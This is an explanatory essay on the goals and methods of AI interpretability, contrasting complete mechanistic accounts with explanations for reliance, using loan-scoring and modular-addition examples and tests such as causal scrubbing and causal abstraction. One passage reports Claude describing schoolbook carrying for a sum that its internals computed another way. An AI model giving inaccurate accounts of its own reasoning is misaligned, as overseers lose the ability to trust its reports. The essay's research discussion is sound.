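# Goals of interpretability: complete mechanistic understanding or explanation for reliance

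## What interpretability studies and the two goals it can serve

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained models produce their outputs. Most of these models are neural networks, a family that includes the language models behind chatbots and many systems that sort images, score loan applications or read medical scans. Developers choose a network's general layout and training procedure, but the rules it uses to reach its answers emerge from training. A company can have access to every number inside a working system and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

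Some researchers who want to close that gap aim for a complete account, which describes everything in a network's computation that affects its behaviour. Others look for an explanation for reliance, which covers only what someone needs to know to decide whether and when to rely on the system. The difference is easiest to see after looking at a network small enough to understand completely.

### What a neural network computes

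A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It does this in layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total. In one common design, it passes on zero if the total is negative. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

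Suppose a lender has a network with two inputs, an applicant's income and debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Neuron A computes income minus debts, and neuron B computes twice the debts minus income. Each neuron passes on its total, or 0 if the total is negative. The network's output is A's activation minus twice B's, and the lender approves the loan if the output is above zero. If an applicant earns $30,000 and owes $20,000, both neurons pass on 1, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1 and the lender refuses the loan. If an applicant earns $50,000 and owes $20,000, A passes on 3 and B passes on 0 because its total is −1, so the output is 3 and the lender approves the loan.

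Six weights specify this network completely, but they explain it poorly. A few lines of algebra give a better explanation by showing that, for anyone with an income, the network approves exactly when debts are below 60% of income. The 60% figure is not one of the weights, so someone has to derive it from them.

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Software first converts the text into numbers, an added mechanism called attention carries information from one word's position to another's, and the output is a score for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, and no one has done the algebra for them. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error,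 and repeats this very many times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have to design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Asking the model is an unreliable way around this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the company's model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But the researchers found that one path inside the network had estimated the rough size of the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to do addition separately.

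### The comparison with a compiled program

Programmers face a similar problem. A compiler translates their source code, which people can read, into a binary, a long sequence of instructions for the machine. Someone who has only the binary can sometimes work out what the program does, which is called reverse engineering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah proposed treating a trained network the same way. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's layout to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. The research that grew around this idea is called mechanistic interpretability, and Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines the field by the same comparison.

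Nobody can understand a large network by trying all its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of values in each one. Programs with many inputs have the same problem, so programmers read the code, which is finite and vastly shorter than a list of everything the program could do. A network's weights are also finite. In the lender's case, one sentence about 60% covers every possible applicant, and Olah hopes that larger networks also have descriptions that cover all their inputs at once.

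Someone who reverse engineers a binary knows that a readable original once existed, but Olah (2023) points out in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that there was never anything like source code between a network's training objective and the finished network. Researchers who study a network are therefore trying to write that source code for the first time, with no guarantee that it will be readable. Olah does not expect it to be short, either, and guesses that any interesting network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

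### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

An engineer reading a binary has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables. In a neural network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. One image-recognition network that Olah studied has a neuron that responds to cars, so "contains a car" is a feature of that network. This definition is not settled. Olah objects to counting every function of the input as a feature, since an arbitrary mixture such as "car and cat" would then qualify. He would prefer to define features as the independent units that a network's representation breaks up into. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that researchers use the word both for the property and for the part of the network that represents it.

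A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The car neuron is part of a circuit in which it receives positive weights from neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit, in a small language model trained on computer code, that closes quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. A handful of connections record the type of the opening mark and copy it to the end.

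Researchers usually test whether those connections are responsible for the behavior by ablation, which means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activations, and seeing what changes. If the lender's neuron B always passes on 0, the applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2 gets an output of 1 and an approval, so B was responsible for the refusal. When OpenAI's researchers removed everything except the quotation circuit, it still did its task. When they removed only the circuit's few connections, the model failed. The technical paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), explains that they froze the removed parts at their average activation over the training text instead of setting them to zero.

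OpenAI trained that model by forcing most of its weights to zero so that its parts would be easier to tell apart. In ordinary networks, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. The overlap does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together. In Olah's account of experiments on toy networks, five such features shared a two-dimensional space.

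If features overlap in this way, researchers cannot separate them by looking at neurons one at a time. They can try to do so with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on chat conversations tend to yield usable features for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on general text mostly do not. The list of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's training data, which is a weakness in a method meant to find the network's own units.

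When researchers know which property interests them, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects that property from a model's activations. A probe on a loan model might detect whether the applicant is over sixty. Success would not prove that the model uses age, because probes detect correlations, and the activations may contain information that plays no part in the decision. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. For example, Anthropic's team found that features for Texas were active when Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

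Steering uses the same kind of intervention to change behaviour, by adding or subtracting a direction in the activations. In one example, Claude was completing a rhymed couplet, and the feature for "rabbit", which would end the second line, was active before Claude began that line. When researchers subtracted the feature, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead.

### Reliance, trust and Lipton's question

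All of these tools can serve either goal. Much mechanistic work aims for a complete account. OpenAI, for example, describes the field as one that "seeks to completely reverse engineer a model's computations". Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more loosely, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical end. Under the second part of that definition, a partial explanation is enough if it achieves the practical end.

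When the goal is to help someone depend on a system, it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior of acting on the system's output. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew kept relying on it for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground.

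Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, cite an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They also found that researchers use "trust" for different measurements. One study counted how often people followed a model's prediction, while another used a questionnaire. Some philosophers would not apply the word to machines at all, because an object cannot betray anyone. A high level of trust is also not evidence of good judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

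In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) observed that many papers justified interpretability as a means to trust without explaining what trust was, and asked whether trust requires "a low-level mechanistic understanding of models". Lipton then considered several meanings of the word. If trust is just confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, people may feel it towards a model they understand well, even when that understanding serves no purpose. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objective when that differs from the training objective. For example, a model that forecasts crime may be accurate about its data but fail to account for racial bias in them.

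Lipton's remaining sense of trust, being comfortable handing over control to a model, is closest to reliance. It depends on "for which examples it is right" as well as how often. Handing over to a model that errs only where people also err makes the results no worse, but a model that errs where people would have been right needs supervision, even if its overall score is higher. This kind of trust does not depend on understanding mechanisms, so a long record of past errors could be enough to support it, at least while new cases resemble the old ones.

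Lipton also separated two ways of making a model interpretable. Transparency means understanding how the model works. In its strictest form, a person could step through every calculation in reasonable time, which is possible with the lender's six weights but not with any large network. Post hoc explanation means extracting useful information after the fact, for example by pointing to similar past cases, without necessarily showing how the model works. Lipton remarks that people explain their own decisions this way, even though their brains remain black boxes.

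### One refused loan

Real lenders often avoid the problem by choosing simple models. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its scoring models with logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, and has cited interpretability as a reason, according to Lipton. But suppose a lender uses a large network with hundreds of inputs, and the network recommends refusing an applicant.

A complete account would have to list every feature the network represents, including any that people have no word for, and show how the weights build each feature from the inputs and combine the features into a score. It would have to hold for every possible applicant, so it would include even a rule that applies only to a one-in-a-million combination of job, address and repayment history. The refused applicant's case would follow from this account, as would every other applicant's.

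The loan officer only needs to decide whether to follow the model's recommendation on this application. It helps to know which factors weighed most, since one of them may rest on an outdated record, and whether the model has done well on similar applicants. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) make the second point a requirement in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST. They say a system should identify cases that fall outside its design or in which its answers are unreliable. In the United States the lender must also give the applicant reasons. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, asks for the principal reasons in its official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, and considers more than four unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the notice can simply name a factor, such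 as "length of residence", without describing how or why it counted.

An auditor looks at the whole body of decisions, partly to find out whether race, sex or another protected characteristic affects them, directly or through a stand-in such as a postcode. In April 2026, according to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page, the regulator removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could break the federal credit rule because of its unequal results. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that it is still illegal to treat people differently on protected grounds or to deliberately use neutral criteria as proxies for them. State law or the Fair Housing Act may still prohibit practices with unequal results. For an auditor concerned only with the federal credit rule, a gap in approval rates is now less conclusive, and what the model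 takes into account matters more.

The auditor must also check that the reasons in the notices are true. Lenders with opaque models often generate these reasons with post hoc methods. The CFPB warned in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that such methods only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate them.

For the developer, the refusal is a possible fault to trace and repair. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The prediction matched the records, but using it to decide whom to treat first would have been dangerous. A developer who finds something similar in a loan model needs to know which pattern the network learned, where in the data it came from, and what else will change if they remove it. This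 can require studying features and circuits, but only those involved in the fault.

The complete account would not necessarily give any of these people what they need. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion in a case like the applicant's, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the customer is entitled to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step description of the procedure meets that standard, as the commentary *Explaining Credit Scores* reports. But a short list of reasons can be clear to the customer and still misdescribe what the network computed, and the customer has no way to find out.

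## What a complete account would be and how it is tested

A complete account includes everything that affects a network's behaviour, but this definition leaves open who must be able to use the account and how. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argued in an essay that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully, but conceded that nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied with objections to three possible meanings of the phrase.

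### Three readings of full understanding

On the most demanding reading, complete understanding means that one particular person can answer any question about the network without passing it to another system. Shah thinks this is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. This is hard to dispute for a large language model, which has learned facts about law, chemistry and grammar that no single person knows. A full description of the network would have to include them. But the obstacle is size, so it does not apply to a network like the lender's, which has six weights.

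On a weaker reading, the person can take as long as they need over any one question and look up only the relevant details. Shah replies that they cannot be certain of the answer until they have shown that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. For example, an auditor who asks whether a loan model ever uses an applicant's postcode has to rule out every path from the postcode to the output, so finding one circuit that ignores postcodes is not enough. Shah is right about the amount of work, but the point about human memory is weaker here, because mathematicians check long proofs line by line without holding the whole proof in their heads. People could check a written account of a network the same way if it came in separate pieces, and some researchers already try to turn explanations of small networks into compact formal proofs. Still, the objection shows that a complete account must include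 a claim about everything it leaves out, and that someone has to check that claim too.

The most modest reading requires only good arguments, not proof, that make a person's answers much more reliable than less ambitious methods could. Shah was once more optimistic about this but now doubts it because of what researchers have found inside language models. When they remove one part, other parts sometimes compensate, which they call self-repair, so measuring a part's effect by removing it may underestimate that effect. Some attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text, also reduce the likelihood of the answer that the rest of the network favours, so someone who studies only the parts that favour the answer will overestimate their effect.

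Shah also asks why research that has lowered its goal this far should still count as ambitious and not pragmatic. The two approaches still differ in that pragmatic researchers judge their work by how well it performs on tasks, while ambitious researchers judge theirs by how closely their account matches the network. The modest reading therefore depends on how good the tests of that match are. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and plan to tighten them as their methods improve.

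### A network that adds by rotating

One of the most nearly complete accounts is of a network that does a single kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the right output is 37, because 150 is 113 + 37. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

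The network learned to do this by rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, a hand that moves 100 hours and then another 50 ends up at 37, since a full turn changes nothing. The network uses several such hands that move at different speeds. For a hand with speed k, each hour corresponds to an angle w = 2πk/113. The network first converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Its attention heads and neurons then combine these according to two identities from school trigonometry:

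cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights use a third identity to give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the correct remainder.

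With a single speed, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At speed 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of a full turn. The network therefore adds the scores for five speeds, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At speed 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five speeds had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

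Much of the evidence for this account comes from the weights and activations. The network's representation of its inputs contains waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The weights from the neurons to the output reduce to ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies, with a remainder of under 0.55%. Along those directions, the predicted sines and cosines of w(a + b) explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance.

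The researchers then used ablation to check that the network depends on these waves. They measured its loss, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting only the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than random guessing.

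The 70% improvement is good evidence that the account describes how the network solves the problem. It also shows that the account is not quite complete, because what the researchers removed had affected the output, if only by making it slightly worse. Their formula for the final scores explains 95% of the variance, and 79 neurons do not fit the simple formulas well. The account therefore explains the network's answers better than its confidence in them. The researchers could run the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

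The account revealed progress that the network's answers had hidden. The network first memorised its training examples but kept failing on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new pairs jumped, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which speeds to look for, they could measure how well the half-trained network did with those speeds alone. Its performance on this test began to improve thousands of passes before the jump.

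The account holds for the networks they studied, but not for every network that learns the task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues later found that networks can learn a different method for the same sum, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock" method. They also found that one network can run several methods in parallel.

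### Ablation, and the choice of what to put back

In a language model, the result of an ablation depends on which inputs the researchers use and what they put in place of the removed activations. A standard test case is the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". In 2022 researchers found a circuit for this task that contains more than two dozen attention heads. To test such a circuit, researchers keep it running and set every other component to its average activation.

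If researchers freeze the parts outside the circuit at their average over sentences from the task, those parts still carry whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. If they average over all kinds of training text instead, the circuit has to supply that information itself. OpenAI's sparse quotation-mark circuit passed this second, stricter test.

Freezing parts of a network at zero or at an average may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, recommends resampling instead. The tester replaces a part's activation with the one it has on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the part takes in normal use, but it carries no information about the current input.

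Even a careful ablation supports only certain conclusions. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the evidence they need, using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. In their example of a model that refuses harmful requests, a probe that predicts refusals shows only a correlation. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows a causal effect, but only for the prompts in the experiment. The claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it had complied with is counterfactual and needs still stronger evidence. Evidence that some parts are sufficient to change a behaviour also does not show that they are necessary, since other parts might be able to produce the same change.

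In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments. Papers typically do this by calling something "the circuit" when the evidence shows only that it is a circuit and others may exist.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, confines it to one place and contains nothing superfluous. An automatic search that tries many combinations of parts may find a circuit that passes the first test without finding anything the network normally does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that pruning a model can produce a circuit with low loss even on a nonsense task. In that case, the search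 itself has produced part of the performance that researchers attribute to the network.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed resampling into a general test of hypotheses. A researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each one. In Redwood's example, a network reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C play no role.

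If this is right, part A should treat 5 and 8 alike, so its activation from a run on (8, 0, 4) can replace its activation in a run on (5, 6, 7) without harming performance. Part C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works back from the output towards the input, and at each step it picks a random replacement from the inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. It makes all the swaps in the same run, and the tester measures how much of the network's performance remains. The more detailed a hypothesis is, the more swaps it allows and the more likely it is to fail, so a vague one passes easily.

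Redwood tested explanations of two networks. The first was a small network that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels. Two partly detailed versions of the explanation scored 88% and 84%, while the fully detailed version scored 72%. The second was a two-layer language model with induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared, they help to predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". The simple explanation of these heads scored 35%, and the researchers had to add several more pathways to reach 86%.

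Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later admitted to being confused about what these scores mean. A score of 72% could mean that an explanation is mostly right but lacks some details, or that it has missed something essential. Shlegeris also concluded that no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after this work. But a commenter on Redwood's post who had applied a version of the test to the account of modular addition reported that it held up quite well.

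Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a part detects. A hypothesis that leaves out the parts working against a behaviour can also score too high, which was Shah's concern about negative heads. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add whichever details change the hypothesis's score most. This would reveal an important mechanism that the researcher had overlooked.

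### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should not change the output if the proposed explanation is correct. Causal abstraction also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes as it should under that explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

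Suppose a network receives four symbols and must output yes if both the left pair and the right pair match or if neither does, and no otherwise. A simple causal model of the task has one variable for "the left pair matches" and another for "the right pair matches", and outputs yes when the two are equal. For the input A A B B, both variables are true, so the output is yes. For A C B B, the left variable is false. The tester runs the network on A A B B but replaces the activations that should represent the left pair with those from a run on A C B B. The same swap in the causal model makes the left variable false and leaves the right one true, so the model's output becomes no. If the network's output also changes to no, the network passes that trial. Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials it passes.

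To run this test, researchers must know where in the network each variable is. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation, because researchers who try the wrong places may miss a structure that is there. A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Newer methods therefore learn an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates where each variable has its own place. Researchers make the swap in those coordinates and convert the result back. The map is usually linear, in effect a rotation of the activations.

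### Description length

A printout of all the weights would pass every one of these tests, since it leaves out nothing, and it would explain nothing. Description length is a way to count this against it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the cost of describing a network into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour

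In the lender's case, the rule "approve if debts are below 60% of income" is short and needs no corrections if it only has to give the network's decision. "Approve if debts are below 50% of income" is just as short, but it needs a correction for every applicant whose debts are between 50% and 60% of income. If the explanation has to give the network's numerical output, the 60% rule needs corrections too, because it does not distinguish a narrow approval from a clear one.

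Gauderis and colleagues set a minimum standard of accuracy and look for the shortest explanation that meets it. They also require each part of an explanation to account for the matching part of the network. This requirement comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who distinguish explanations that match only a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. The 60% rule doesn't meet the requirement because it leaves out both of the lender's neurons.

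The main difficulty is that an explanation's length depends on the language used. "Add the angles" is a short description of the modular addition network only for a reader who knows some trigonometry. Gauderis and colleagues get around this by measuring length in terms of the network's own structure, which a computer can do, and they prove that under certain conditions a shorter structure gives people a shorter explanation. Researchers also use description length to search for explanations. In the podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (AXRP, 2025), Sharkey discusses a method that splits a network's weights to minimise what its inventors call mechanistic description length.

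Weights may be a better starting point for a complete account than activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* describes a hypothetical model that represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits respond to "elephant" and others to "size". If researchers describe the activations as a list of animals, any circuit that uses size will appear to have a thousand connections. If they use a list of attributes instead, any circuit that uses elephants will appear to have fifty. Combining the lists counts everything twice. No single list of features makes the whole network simple, so Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first and deriving the features from them. A commenter objected that animals which are only bundles of attributes are not separate features at all. If real networks work like Bushnaq's example, no list of features from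 a sparse autoencoder, however long, can be the basis of a complete account.

### Why "loss recovered" misleads

Researchers rarely calculate the full cost of correcting an explanation. For sparse autoencoders they have usually reported a simpler figure, the loss recovered. They replace the activations at one point in a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Then they compare this damage with the damage from setting those activations to zero:

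loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

A reply to Bushnaq gives a plausible example in which the original loss is 2, the loss with the autoencoder is 3 and the loss with the activations set to zero is 13, so the autoencoder has recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%. This figure makes the reconstruction look more complete than it is, because setting the activations to zero practically destroys the model and almost anything looks good by comparison. *Dmitry's Koan* makes a similar point about language models in general. Statistics on sequences of three or four words are enough to explain almost all of the loss of a model with 80 billion weights, but most of what makes a large model impressive is in the small remainder.

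Bushnaq proposes instead to measure the damage by how much computing power it would take to train a new model that is only as good as the damaged one. This can be estimated because a language model's loss falls fairly regularly as the computing power used in training increases. By this measure, the best result Bushnaq knew of was for an autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports roughly the same damage, equivalent to training the model with about a tenth of the computing power. Bushnaq guessed that most other autoencoders of the time did worse, some of them equivalent to training with a hundredth of the original computing power. Each figure is for one autoencoder at one point in the model, whereas an account of whole circuits would need several.

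The conversion is only approximate. Conmy, another researcher who works on autoencoders, points out that it takes more resources because it also requires data on smaller models, and he regards it as a supplement to loss recovered, not a replacement. The conversion also does not show which abilities the damaged model has lost, and an autoencoder that misses a great deal may still detect the one feature an auditor is interested in. It is still strong evidence against completeness, since a description that loses what nine-tenths of the training achieved has clearly left out things that affect behaviour.

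### Limits in principle

Several different explanations can pass the same test, so better measurements would not solve every problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites exhaustive searches of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues, who found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many remained even after they selected for circuits as faithful and as small as possible. One cause is redundancy. If a network contains two circuits that can each produce the behaviour on their own, either will pass a test of sufficiency, and removing one may not change the behaviour.

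A complete account is still possible with redundancy of this kind, since it can describe both circuits. A harder case is when two explanations attribute different algorithms to the same parts and both fit every experiment so far. More varied interventions may distinguish them, and until they do, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that still fits. The results therefore undermine claims to have found the one true mechanism based on a single passed test, but they do not show that no such mechanism exists.

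The paper takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people and found apparent signs of activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. Similarly, interpretability researchers have found plausible features and circuits in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one demonstration, a probe on a random language model could partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. This worked because random weights still pass on information about the words in a review, and the probe learns to use it. When researchers trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers, the features often scored about as well on standard quality measures as those from trained models.

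A high score is therefore not enough to show that a method has found something the network learned. Researchers can check by running the same method on randomised copies of the network. By chance alone, the trained network would outscore all of 20 random copies with a probability of 1 in 21. The modular addition account passed an informal version of this check, because its five speeds did not help the network during early training, when it was only memorising. An explanation that fails such a check might still be true, but its score is not evidence for it.

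Causal abstraction has a more specific weakness, which comes from the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
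- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

A layer that still contains the whole input contains everything needed to work out what the algorithm would do. A sufficiently flexible map can work this out itself and then set the activations to whatever produces the required output. The map's computation is then wrongly attributed to the network.

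The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On the "Juana and Kristi" sentences, language models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. But when the researchers tested a map on names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had partly memorised its examples. Linear maps did not produce a match so easily, and their accuracy followed the network's real ability more closely as training went on.

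Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction means little without an assumption about how networks store information. Results from linear maps are still useful if networks store the relevant variables linearly, but there is evidence that networks store some variables in other ways. More flexible maps would cover those cases, but no one has a principled rule for how much flexibility is too much. Until there is one, testing a map on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

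Finding the right explanation among all the possible ones is also hard. A network with only 100 parts has about 10³⁰ subsets that could be circuits. Federico Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for circuits, including searches for the smallest one, are computationally intractable even in simple layered networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not make them tractable. Unless P equals NP, no method is guaranteed to solve every case of these problems in time polynomial in the size of the network.

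These proofs cover the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues found that some less demanding searches are tractable. A complete account also does not have to use the smallest circuits. It can contain some superfluous parts and still be correct, although it will take longer to read and check.

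## How much of any network has been explained so far

Worst-case proofs leave open how fully researchers can explain the networks people actually train. So far, the most complete explanations cover very small networks. In January 2026, a group that specialises in the problem believed it more or less fully understood a network with 32 weights, but had tried and failed to understand one with 432.

### Networks with a few hundred weights

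The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has trained a collection of networks on simple tasks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC offers them as test cases to anyone who hopes to explain a network completely. Hilton thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

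The task that ARC has studied longest is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is "third". The network reads the numbers one at a time. At each step, every neuron combines the new number with the neurons' activations from the previous step, and passes on 0 if the total is negative. After the last number, the output weights turn the activations into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

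The smallest network Hilton discusses has two neurons and ten weights. Its lists contain only two numbers, so it has to point to the smaller one. Hilton gives a hand-built version in which every weight is 1 or −1. Both neurons start at 0. At each step, neuron A takes the new number, subtracts its own last activation and adds B's. Neuron B does the same with all the signs reversed. If a neuron's total is negative, it outputs 0. If the list is 3, 5, then after the first number A is 3 and B is 0. After the second, A is 5 − 3 + 0 = 2, and B's total is −5 + 3 − 0 = −2, so B is 0. The score for the first position is A − B = 2 and the score for the second is B − A = −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

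The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC can explain both its errors and its successes. If each possible pair is a point on a plane, the network's arithmetic divides the plane into a few wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a multiple of the first number minus a multiple of the second. In two of the wedges, those multiples have to be almost equal for the answers to be right. They are very slightly unequal, so the network switches its answer along a line just beside the correct one. The errors lie in the sliver between the two lines, and its size, calculated from the weights, closely matches the measured error rate.

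That calculation is an example of what ARC means by an explanation. Hilton equates explaining a network with producing a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of its average behaviour calculated from its weights instead of from test runs. To judge whether an estimate amounts to full understanding, ARC adds up how surprising it is in bits, with a one-in-1,000 coincidence counting as about ten. The total includes surprising results within the calculation and anything about the network's accuracy that is still surprising afterwards. ARC counts the network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits by which training narrowed down the choice of weights. For the ten-weight network the total is about 40 bits, which Hilton finds plausible because training had to make those two multiples almost equal.

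This standard excludes explanations that check every case. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in a longer calculation the checks would soon take more bits than a list of all the weights.

The 32-weight network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network to avoid checking every region separately. ARC's estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as running the network on random lists. Hilton believes ARC more or less fully understands the network, though with less confidence than for the smaller network. ARC also used the analysis to hand-write an improved network that is right 99.99% of the time.

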